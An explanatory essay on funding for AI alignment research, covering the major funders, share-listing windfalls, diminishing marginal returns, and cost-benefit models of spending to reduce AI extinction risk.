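# Spending on alignment research: can more money buy more progress?

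## What is spent on alignment research and how its efficiency is judged

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check the systems closely. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers train a model, look for situations where it misbehaves, and try to find the cause. Some of it is theoretical and draws on cryptography, economics and cognitive science. Alignment research is part of safety work, which covers everything people do to reduce severe risks from AI, including evaluations, computer security, policy and advocacy.

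Spending on alignment research goes largely to salaries, which have to compete with those at frontier companies (the companies that develop the most capable models). It also pays for the computing power needed for experiments on large models, training programmes that bring in newcomers from other fields, and new organisations. The money comes from frontier companies, philanthropists and governments. No reliable total exists, mainly because the companies mostly do not disclose what they spend.

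### Who spends, and how much

OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research, but gives no sum. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, will keep much of its safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) within the company, also without giving a figure. Spending would be hard to calculate even for a company that wanted to, because alignment research overlaps with product development. OpenAI describes its safety work as tightly integrated with building and deploying models, and an engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions improves both the product and its alignment.

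Unpublished spending on alignment research could be larger than all the published figures. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*, Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due within a year. If one percent of that went to alignment research, it would be about $700 million. Outsiders cannot tell whether the real share is higher or lower.

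Philanthropic spending is easier to see, and one funder dominates it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, along with other donors' money. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

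These figures include security and field-building (recruiting and training people) as well as alignment. They are also commitments, which can run over several years. A recent grant to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, provides more than $70 million over two years. A billion dollars committed in 2026 may therefore fund less than a billion dollars of research that year.

Governments spend less. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state research body, created the Alignment Project, an international fund for independent alignment research. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the fund had £27 million for some 60 projects in February 2026, and offers computing power and mentorship alongside the grants. The average is about £450,000 a project, within the £50,000 to £1 million that OpenAI describes as the usual range. Only part of the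 money is public. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds, as well as British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. The whole fund is worth roughly $36 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August to its broader portfolio, but OpenAI still described it that winter as one of the largest dedicated efforts of its kind.

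The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the hardest funder to classify. In March 2026 it pledged to give at least $1 billion over the following year, but most of the stated purposes are outside safety, so the full sum should not be counted as safety spending. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) lists life science and health research, and the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. Safety falls under a programme for "AI resilience", which includes a strand on model safety covering independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists that strand alongside biological threats, cyber threats and the effect of AI on young people, and describes the technical alignment problem as "only one part of the puzzle".

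It is unclear how much of the billion will go to model safety, let alone alignment. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported in March that details of specific programmes were still to come. Large grants since then have gone to other purposes. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 community nonprofits that share $50 million. The Foundation has paid for alignment before, on a small scale. According to Observer, the $7.6 million it disbursed in 2024 included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on aligning systems more capable than people. Until the Foundation publishes a breakdown, it is prudent to leave the billion out of any alignment total.

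### The money that may follow the share listings

Far larger sums may become available. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the listing price.

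The value of the founders' pledge has changed widely in the weeks since then. The shares opened at $111.50. They fell below the listing price within four trading days and later reached a low of $73.85, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). By 4 December they stood at $126, according to MarketBeat. If the pledge is scaled with the share price, it was worth about $100 billion at the low and about $170 billion on 4 December. The difference is about 70 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

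In addition to the founders' pledge, Anthropic has promised 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund and matches its staff's share donations, at three to one for those with longer tenure. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates of about $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add a further 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund for each 50 percent rise in the company's value, and puts the total set aside for public purposes at roughly 20 percent of Anthropic. That stake is worth about $300 billion at the listing valuation.

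Almost none of this money is labelled "alignment". The uses Anthropic has named for its fund are gifts to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups, and help with AI's effects on the labour market, for which it had already committed $200 million. The staff may choose differently. TechCrunch's interviews, as summarised by UA.News, suggest that their money will probably go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare.

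Little of the money has had time to reach recipients. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, although MarketBeat expects some locked-up shares to be released on 15 December. Gifts that have drawn notice around the listing include $50 million from Anthropic to the city of San Francisco and a co-founder's planned donation to a federal savings programme for children.

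Only projections exist for the yearly flow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure is modelled and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. OpenAI had not done so by early December. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure, at least $37 billion, using what KSL calls napkin math. An OpenAI listing would also reprice the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake, which OpenAI valued at $130 billion in October 2025.

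Both projections cover every charitable cause. Alignment research would receive $1 billion a year if it got 2.5% of Berger's sum and $10 billion if it got 25%. Nothing published so far shows which guess is closer. Even $1 billion a year would be a lot for a field of this size to absorb, which is why the return on further spending matters.

### Average return, marginal return and the funding bar

People who argue about whether alignment research "needs money" often have different measures of return in mind. The average return is total progress divided by total spending. The marginal return is the progress from the next dollar, which can be far below the average because sensible funders pay for the best projects first.

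Suppose that projects in some field fall into four batches, each costing $100 million a year, and that progress comes in units.

| Yearly spending | Progress from the last $100 million | Total progress | Average per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $200 million | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| $300 million | 20 | 170 | 57 |
| $400 million | 5 | 175 | 44 |

At $400 million of spending, the average is still 44 units per $100 million, but the last $100 million bought only 5. A donor who judged the field by its average would greatly overestimate what a further gift could do.

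A funding bar is the lowest expected return at which a funder will make a grant. Absorptive capacity is how much a field or an organisation can spend in a year before its marginal return falls below that bar. The field in the table can absorb $200 million if the bar is 40 units per $100 million, and $300 million if the bar is 10.

If the field is spending $200 million, the funder with the higher bar considers it fully funded, while the funder with the lower bar considers it $100 million short. They can agree on every number in the table, including that the next $100 million would buy only a fifth of what the first did. It can therefore be true both that the field is short of money and that the next dollar would achieve little. Further study of the research wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the funders differ on how good a use of money has to be before they will pay for it.

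A funder's bar for accepting projects depends mostly on what else the money could do, in other causes or in later years. A funder whose fortune triples will normally accept weaker projects, even though the projects haven't changed. The Anthropic listing therefore matters as much for its effect on the bar as for the money it brings. The bar also explains how a funder can have plenty of money and still reject proposals. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many, "even good ones", in a year when it commits over $1 billion. Researchers whose good proposals are rejected will reasonably report a shortage of funding.

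The table leaves out an important difficulty, which is that alignment research has no agreed unit of progress. In medicine, clinical trials eventually expose a drug that does not work. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a forum post from the summer of 2023, argued that alignment has no comparable test. Funders estimate returns by judgement before the work is done, and often afterwards too. Claims that the marginal return is high or low therefore rest on opinions about particular people and projects, and seldom on measurements of how progress changes with spending.

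### How the common view reversed

In 2021, people usually complained that there were too few projects to fund. One estimate at the time was that $5 billion to $10 billion was available for promising alignment work, and grantmakers (the people who find and assess projects for a funder) often had money left over after funding every project they liked.

In 2022 the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave freely and set a low bar for grants. New projects started and more people joined the field. The exchange collapsed that November, some promised grants never arrived, and the larger field looked for money elsewhere. By mid-2023 money had become scarce. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported, mostly from word of mouth, that one grant round had drawn far more acceptable applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund,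 a source of small grants, could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar.

Even then, the shortage was uneven. According to figures in the same discussion, Open Philanthropy spent over $70 million on AI safety in 2022 through 53 grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund spent around $5 million on 135 grants averaging $38,000. An established organisation could have found funding plentiful in the same year that a lone researcher found it scarce. Some of Open Philanthropy's staff reportedly said the shortage they faced was of grantmakers.

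People still described alignment funding as scarce in early 2025. More than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety then came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The foundation still had billions, but it had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups.

By the autumn of 2026, the common view was again that money was plentiful. Coefficient Giving now sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact. In 2021, the complaint was a lack of projects. Some caution remains after FTX. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit for wild animal welfare and hopes for some of the new money himself, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

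## The case that alignment research cannot use much more money well

Funders pay for the best projects first, so later grants tend to go to weaker ones. One reason is that new researchers and organisations may be less able than those already funded. But returns would fall even if every researcher were equally good, because the first hundred people in a field can take its most important problems and those who join later have to choose from what is left.

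Extra money would also be slow to increase the number of people who can pick questions worth answering, supervise newcomers and tell good proposals from poor ones, because these skills usually take years to learn. A donor could double every salary in the field within a month, but if the same people went on doing the same work, the research would hardly change. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, told reporters after the Anthropic listing that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", according to the television station WFTV.

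If both points hold, the marginal return falls quickly as spending rises. A windfall many times the size of the field's budget would go mostly to projects that funders used to reject, or to higher pay for people they already support.

Recent events only partly support the argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a blog post from September 2026, told small donors that billionaires "have most of the obvious things covered" in AI safety and suggested they give to political candidates instead. It also announced that Coefficient Giving was looking for people to found new safety organisations, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Coefficient Giving is probably seeking founders because it has run short of organisations to fund.

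On the other hand, the supply of good projects can grow. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes assessing applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety among other causes. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the fund could support. A count of fundable projects in any one year can therefore understate how much money the field could use a few years later.

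### One observer's estimates

One observer of AI safety philanthropy estimated in 2026 that almost $100 billion would be available to it, mostly from Anthropic shareholders, while safety nonprofits were using about $1 billion a year. The observer also estimated that the best grants still open to a donor were several times worse than the average grant, and that doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve the marginal return.

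The observer concluded that donors had about 30 times more money than safety organisations could use, partly because unspent money can be invested and grow. If donors invest well, eight years of funding at $1 billion a year would cost only about $2 billion today. That assumption is generous, because it requires investments to grow by at least 50% a year. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even with no growth, eight years would cost $8 billion, less than a tenth of the money.

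These figures are one person's judgement, and they cover safety nonprofits in general, not alignment research alone. The $100 billion is especially open to dispute. Another person the observer considered reasonable put it at $40 billion. A later estimate, from 2026, was about 7 percent of Anthropic's shares, or $105 billion at the listing valuation, based on guesses about how much founders, staff and investors would each give to good-quality safety work. All such sums could shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low" and reported an estimate of 10 percent from Claude.

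The observer advised donors to spend faster, since those who expect far more money later gain little by saving now. The observer also advised them to look into buying research from AI systems as a possible use for much larger sums.

### What it means if doubling halves the return

The estimate that doubling the spending halves the marginal return has large consequences if it continues to hold at higher levels. Let S be yearly spending in billions of dollars. A quantity that halves whenever S doubles is proportional to 1/S. If a dollar at today's level of $1 billion buys one unit of progress, the last dollar buys half a unit at $2 billion and a tenth of a unit at $10 billion. Adding up the marginal returns between $1 billion and $30 billion gives the total gain:

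∫₁³⁰ (1/S) dS = ln 30 ≈ 3.4

The extra $29 billion a year would therefore buy only as much progress as $3.4 billion would if every dollar were as useful as the next dollar spent today. On average, each extra dollar would be 12% as useful as that next dollar. People call these logarithmic returns because the total gain grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress but costs twice as much as the previous doubling.

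Now suppose that the marginal return falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√S. Doubling the spending then leaves 71 percent of the marginal return instead of 50 percent, and the total gain is much larger:

∫₁³⁰ (1/√S) dS = 2(√30 − 1) ≈ 9.0

| Marginal return proportional to | Marginal return left after one doubling | What an extra $29 billion a year buys, at today's margin | Value of the last dollar |
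|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√S | 71% | $9.0 billion | 18 cents |
| 1/S | 50% | $3.4 billion | 3 cents |
| 1/S² | 25% | $1.0 billion | 0.1 cents |

Nobody has measured the exponent. An experienced grantmaker could easily mistake a fall to 71 percent for a fall to 50 percent, because both are guesses about projects that don't exist yet. That mistake would matter to a donor whose funding bar is a tenth of today's marginal return, who should stop at $10 billion a year if the return falls as 1/S but at $100 billion if it falls as 1/√S. The observer's estimate also covered only one doubling of spending, and going from $1 billion to $30 billion takes almost five.

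The observer also estimated that marginal grants are several times worse than average ones, which gives a rough check. If the marginal return had followed 1/√S from the first dollar, the average return would always be exactly twice the marginal return, so a gap of several times suggests a steeper fall. If returns are logarithmic, the marginal return falls as 1/S. The average return is then four times the marginal return at $1 billion if the logarithmic pattern began when the field spent about $18 million a year, which is plausible. The observer's two estimates therefore fit together better under 1/S, but their agreement adds little evidence because both came from the same person.

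### Why returns might be logarithmic

People who compare causes for philanthropists often start by assuming logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this assumption in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He begins with a single problem of difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough test for this is that no tenfold range of costs deserves more than a 30 percent probability.

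A simple way to express such ignorance is to treat every doubling of the cost, within some plausible range, as equally likely to contain D. If the range runs from x to y, the chance that a total spending of z solves the problem is

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the chance added by one more dollar is proportional to 1/z. Suppose that the solution could cost anything from $100 million to $1 trillion. Each tenfold increase in spending then has a 25 percent chance of solving the problem, and each doubling has a chance of about 7.5 percent. The doubling from $100 million costs $100 million, while the doubling from $100 billion costs $100 billion.

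If researchers have spent $10 billion without success, they can rule out every cost below that, and doubling their spending has a 15 percent chance of success instead of 7.5 percent. This makes further spending look better than it did at the outset, but its marginal return still falls as 1/z.

Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field with many separate problems. Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that the hard problems are as valuable as the easy ones. The three groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion to solve, so progress per dollar falls tenfold from one group to the next.

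Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who divide their effort equally among all the problems. In one example, with 100 problems of gradually rising difficulty, doubling the effort cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under exactly logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, which covered a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

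Some evidence comes from other fields. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce both patterns, but so might other causes, such as stricter drug regulation. The paper also mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in young ones. With a square-root relation, the marginal return falls as 1/√S. Alignment research is young, so the more favourable row of the table may be the better guide, although a count of good contributors is only a loose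 measure of progress.

The theory also depends on what it assumes about the problems. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post, points out that the familiar model of low-hanging fruit largely assumes its conclusion. Returns diminish in that model because its problems differ enormously in how promising they are, and nobody has shown that alignment problems differ that much.

The theory also doesn't translate directly into a yearly budget. Cotton-Barratt's z is everything ever spent on a problem, whereas the S in the worked example is spending per year. Crowding limits how much can be spent well in a year, because there are too few supervisors, too few good applicants and too little time to assess proposals. If crowding is the main cause of falling returns, donors can avoid much of the loss by spending more slowly. The same extra $29 billion, spread evenly over ten years,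 would achieve the same as $13.6 billion spent at today's margin, four times what it would achieve in one year. If returns are falling because researchers are running out of easy problems, slower spending helps much less.

The supply of useful problems can also change over time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects diminishing returns in alignment research to be offset by a growing number of researchers and by experiments on models that increasingly resemble the ones that matter, and guesses that progress will be roughly linear over time. Linear progress is compatible with logarithmic returns if spending grows exponentially, so a field can keep advancing at the same pace while each step costs more than the last.

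### A problem that yields only to a large effort

Some critics object that alignment may be one large problem that nobody has got far with. Researchers would then have little to show for years, and would solve it only once they had put in enough effort. If so, the fact that $100 million a year hasn't solved it is weak evidence about what $100 billion a year could do.

A step alone doesn't justify very large spending. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem already contains a step, and uncertainty about its position turns it into a smooth curve with falling returns. The objection becomes strong when people know something about where the step lies. When Covid appeared, nobody had yet spent money on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously had almost no chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. Going from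 $100 billion to $200 billion could have solved it. Cotton-Barratt accepts that his approximation fails when a problem has a large and predictable minimum cost.

Alignment might have a minimum cost of this kind if, for example, a solution required many experiments on models as large as the best commercial ones. Suppose the minimum were $20 billion and the field had spent $5 billion so far. The next billion would solve nothing by itself, and the marginal return would rise as total spending approached $20 billion. The worked example would then be wrong about the curve's direction as well as its steepness.

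No one has shown that alignment has such a minimum. Partial results are also useful, because a method that catches some kinds of misbehaviour makes a model safer even if it misses others. A donor who relies on the threshold argument must also believe that total funding will reach the threshold, because if it stops at $15 billion in the example, the extra $10 billion buys nothing.

### Whether too much money does harm

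If returns merely fall, extra money is at worst wasted. Some people make the stronger claim that it damages work already under way. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said in an online exchange about government funding that he would rather the field had no money than government money.

Wentworth compared alignment with cancer research. Politicians declared a war on cancer and poured money into projects they could not judge, and cancer treatments now pass clinical trials less often than treatments in other areas of medicine. He thought it plausible that a tenfold cut in funding would bring the pass rate back to the usual level, with about the same benefit to patients.

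Wentworth's larger worry was that weak projects lower a field's standards. Researchers gain reputation and grants by impressing their typical colleagues, who may be much less discerning than the best ones. When most people in a field do useless work, they come to reward work that resembles their own. His example was psychology, where celebrated studies later failed to replicate because the typical psychologist could not recognise bad statistics. Because alignment has no equivalent of clinical trials, he expected $100 billion of government money to fill 90 percent or more of the field with useless projects. Good work might continue, but newcomers and funders would struggle to find it.

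Other participants made several replies:

- Even a very wasteful system can produce more than a tiny efficient one. Three hundred perfectly coordinated people would have achieved far less against cancer than the existing field has.
- Machine learning is huge, receives much public money and still progresses quickly. Its experiments give clear feedback, and its leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. Much alignment research is experimental too.
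- France has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the leading prize in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. One participant credited its many secure, publicly funded posts.
- Private grantmakers already rely heavily on superficial signs of quality, so public funders might not do much worse.

The comparison with mathematics is weak, because a mathematician can check a proof, whereas a valid theorem about alignment may have no bearing on real AI systems. The comparison with machine learning is better. Wentworth answered that a field which follows good feedback will neglect the most dangerous problems, because people cannot foresee them. That is a reason to doubt that experimental work is enough, but it doesn't show that more experimental work makes the rest of the field worse.

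The evidence from cancer is also weaker than it looks, because we would expect a lower pass rate if funders tried the most promising treatments first. If ten times the money pays for ten times as many trials and the success rate falls to a third, patients still get more than three times as many treatments. Wentworth was also less sure of harm than his opening position suggests. He was confident only that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than simple multiplication implies. He expected net harm mainly because public money would also speed up capability research, which makes AI systems more able whatever the effect on safety.

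He made an exception for the field's existing funders, who he thought understood the problem well enough to pick useful work. It is unclear whether the new donors will do the same. Many work at an AI company and know the technology well, but one critic expects them to favour the kind of inoffensive research that AI companies already do themselves. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that spending on AI policy through a few visible groups can also provoke opponents and discredit the whole issue. Organised opposition is less of a threat to research, but a reputation for extravagance could still put off other funders.

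Weaker projects could make the whole field less productive by taking up supervisors' time or leading good researchers towards fashionable questions. Even a modest loss of productivity would cancel the benefit of a moderate increase in spending, because existing work is worth much more than the new work. Suppose returns are logarithmic and the average return is four times the marginal return. The present $1 billion a year then achieves what $4 billion would achieve at today's marginal return, and doubling it adds the equivalent of only $0.7 billion. A 15 percent loss of productivity would erase that gain. At $30 billion a year the loss would have to reach 46 percent, but an increase of that size would also bring in far more weak work.

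## The case for spending many times more

People who favour much larger budgets answer these objections in two ways. Some argue that a field's capacity depends on what donors have already paid for, so extra money that would achieve little this year could achieve more later. Others accept that much of the money would achieve little, but think so much is at stake that even inefficient spending is worthwhile. Someone who accepts the second argument could want $30 billion a year even if they doubt that capacity will ever grow.

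### Capacity that grows when donors pay for it

Coefficient Giving explained in September 2026 why it was expanding so quickly. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expects other wealthy donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. An organisation needs time to hire and make plans, so a dollar now is worth more to it than a dollar in two years.

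Coefficient Giving therefore encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans, with more money for computing power and for salaries high enough to attract top researchers. It doesn't think every organisation should grow. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for new technical projects, with more available if the applications were good enough.

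The largest of the new grants, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do alignment research that combines mathematical theory with experiments. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". It is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution will pay its researchers well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it won't match the shares that frontier companies offer. It will also pay for AI systems that help with the reasoning and for processors to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it rules out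 large training runs. A small part of the base grant will fund outside researchers.

The condition on the $52 million is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about how much Resolution can use. If Resolution cannot find enough good people, Coefficient Giving keeps up to a third of the money and can use it elsewhere. The condition also means that no one yet knows whether Resolution can use the full amount.

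Other organisations are growing with the same funder's help. Coefficient Giving cites two whose bigger plans its own staff encouraged:

- Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is working against its developers), is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Stan had reported a $36 million grant a few days earlier, which would fit if that sum covered one year.
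- Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three years. That is at least two and a half times as much per year as it received over the previous four. Epoch's work informs safety decisions but is mostly not alignment research.

Several funders are paying for some of the growth. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies deception and robustness in AI models, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually. Coefficient Giving has given an initial $10 million to a new institute for mathematicians under Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by that September.

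Where no suitable organisation exists, Coefficient Giving tries to get one started. Through its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, it pays talent scouts, offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, and holds days on which applicants pitch their ideas. Teams with a strong record can get more than the standard maximum of $20 million. Coefficient Giving particularly hopes to attract staff of frontier companies, many of whom it thinks could achieve more by starting their own projects. It agrees with sceptics that talent is the bottleneck, but treats the shortage as something money and effort can reduce.

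### What growth would change

The earlier calculation becomes less discouraging if capacity grows. In it, the marginal return halved with every doubling of spending because the field's people and organisations stayed roughly the same. If the number of able researchers and supervisors also doubled, the field could spend twice as much with little or no fall in the marginal return.

A field that doubled its capacity every year could grow from $1 billion to $30 billion a year in about five years, and one that doubled every two years would need about ten. FAR.AI's plan shows that a group of 15 can hope to double in a year. Doubling a whole field is much harder, because organisations that grow quickly often do so by hiring from one another.

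Resolution, for example, drew its founding team from the alignment researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, another alignment group. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the Institute's chief scientist, and the Institute's team had run the Alignment Project. If 20 researchers move to a better-funded organisation and each becomes 50 percent more productive, the field gains the equivalent of ten researchers, even though the new organisation has hired 20.

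Growth also helps only with crowding, and won't bring back easy problems that researchers have already solved.

The grants are good evidence that a funder can commit hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, but they are too recent to show that progress followed. Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures a "proxy" for how many good opportunities it is finding, and says it puts impact ahead of moving money when the two conflict. FAR.AI aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, but this target is not evidence of progress. Resolution's hiring should provide an earlier test, because the conditional $52 million gives its funder a reason to check.

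Coefficient Giving is also the main source of evidence about the quality of its own grants. It doesn't publish a funding bar that outsiders could compare from year to year, so if it finds more projects above the bar, the projects may have improved or the bar may have fallen. There is reason to expect a lower bar, because the funder now thinks time is short and its main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, are eager to give. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, and find this difficult because it keeps growing.

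A lower bar is probably not the whole explanation, because Zvi independently saw worthy applications multiply at a different fund. However, he didn't have time to investigate every promising application and relied heavily on rules of thumb.

Capacity that depends on a few donors can shrink again, as it did after FTX collapsed. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, though Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results. Chen suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, as Anthropic's staff do. If so, a crash in AI shares would reduce several sources of funding at once, just after the field had committed to salaries and computing contracts it could not easily drop.

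### When poor returns are still worth paying for

The argument from the stakes holds even if research capacity doesn't grow. A government might reasonably pay for a flood barrier that has only a small chance of being needed, because a flood would do so much damage. If AI could kill everyone, even a small reduction in that risk might justify an enormous and rather wasteful programme.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts numbers on this argument. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could pay 5 to 10 percent of their income every year to escape it,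 provided the money removed the risk. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

His baseline counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley likewise don't rely on concern for distant generations when they argue, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives governments reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

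To turn the value of life into a budget, Jones needs a relation between spending and risk. Let x be total spending over a decade, measured in years of GDP. The risk of extinction that remains is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)ˣ

The three parameters are:

- δ₀, the risk if nobody spends anything. The baseline is 1 percent.
- φ, the share of that risk that money could ever remove. The baseline is 50 percent.
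- ξ, the share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove. The baseline is also 50 percent.

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent. No amount of money can bring it below 0.5 percent. Society should keep spending until the reduction in risk from the last dollar is worth no more than the consumption people give up for it.

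Jones concludes that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
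| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of the removable risk | 0% | 1.00% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk, society could spend less than in the baseline, because it would need less money to remove most of that risk. Inefficient spending can also be worthwhile. If a year's GDP removed only 20 percent, the model's best budget would still be 7.2 percent of GDP a year, even though ten years of such spending would remove only about 15 percent of the removable risk. At 10 percent, however, the best budget would be zero.

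Jones also ran ten million simulations in which he drew the parameters at random, with the initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, is a minimum. That is about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

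### A problem with the numbers

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check, at least in the March 2025 draft. After allowing for ten years of ageing and a small discount, Jones values an average person's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. Removing all of the removable risk, half a percentage point, is therefore worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP, a figure he also gives. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would remove two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP, but would cost 1.58 years of GDP, almost four times as much.

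The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The draft measures spending as a share of ten years' income, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so lives count for ten times too much. With both in years, the value of the first dollar of spending in the baseline is

ln 2 × 0.005 × 122 ≈ 0.42

or 42 cents. Later dollars do less, so the best budget is zero. Most of the simulated cases would call for no spending either.

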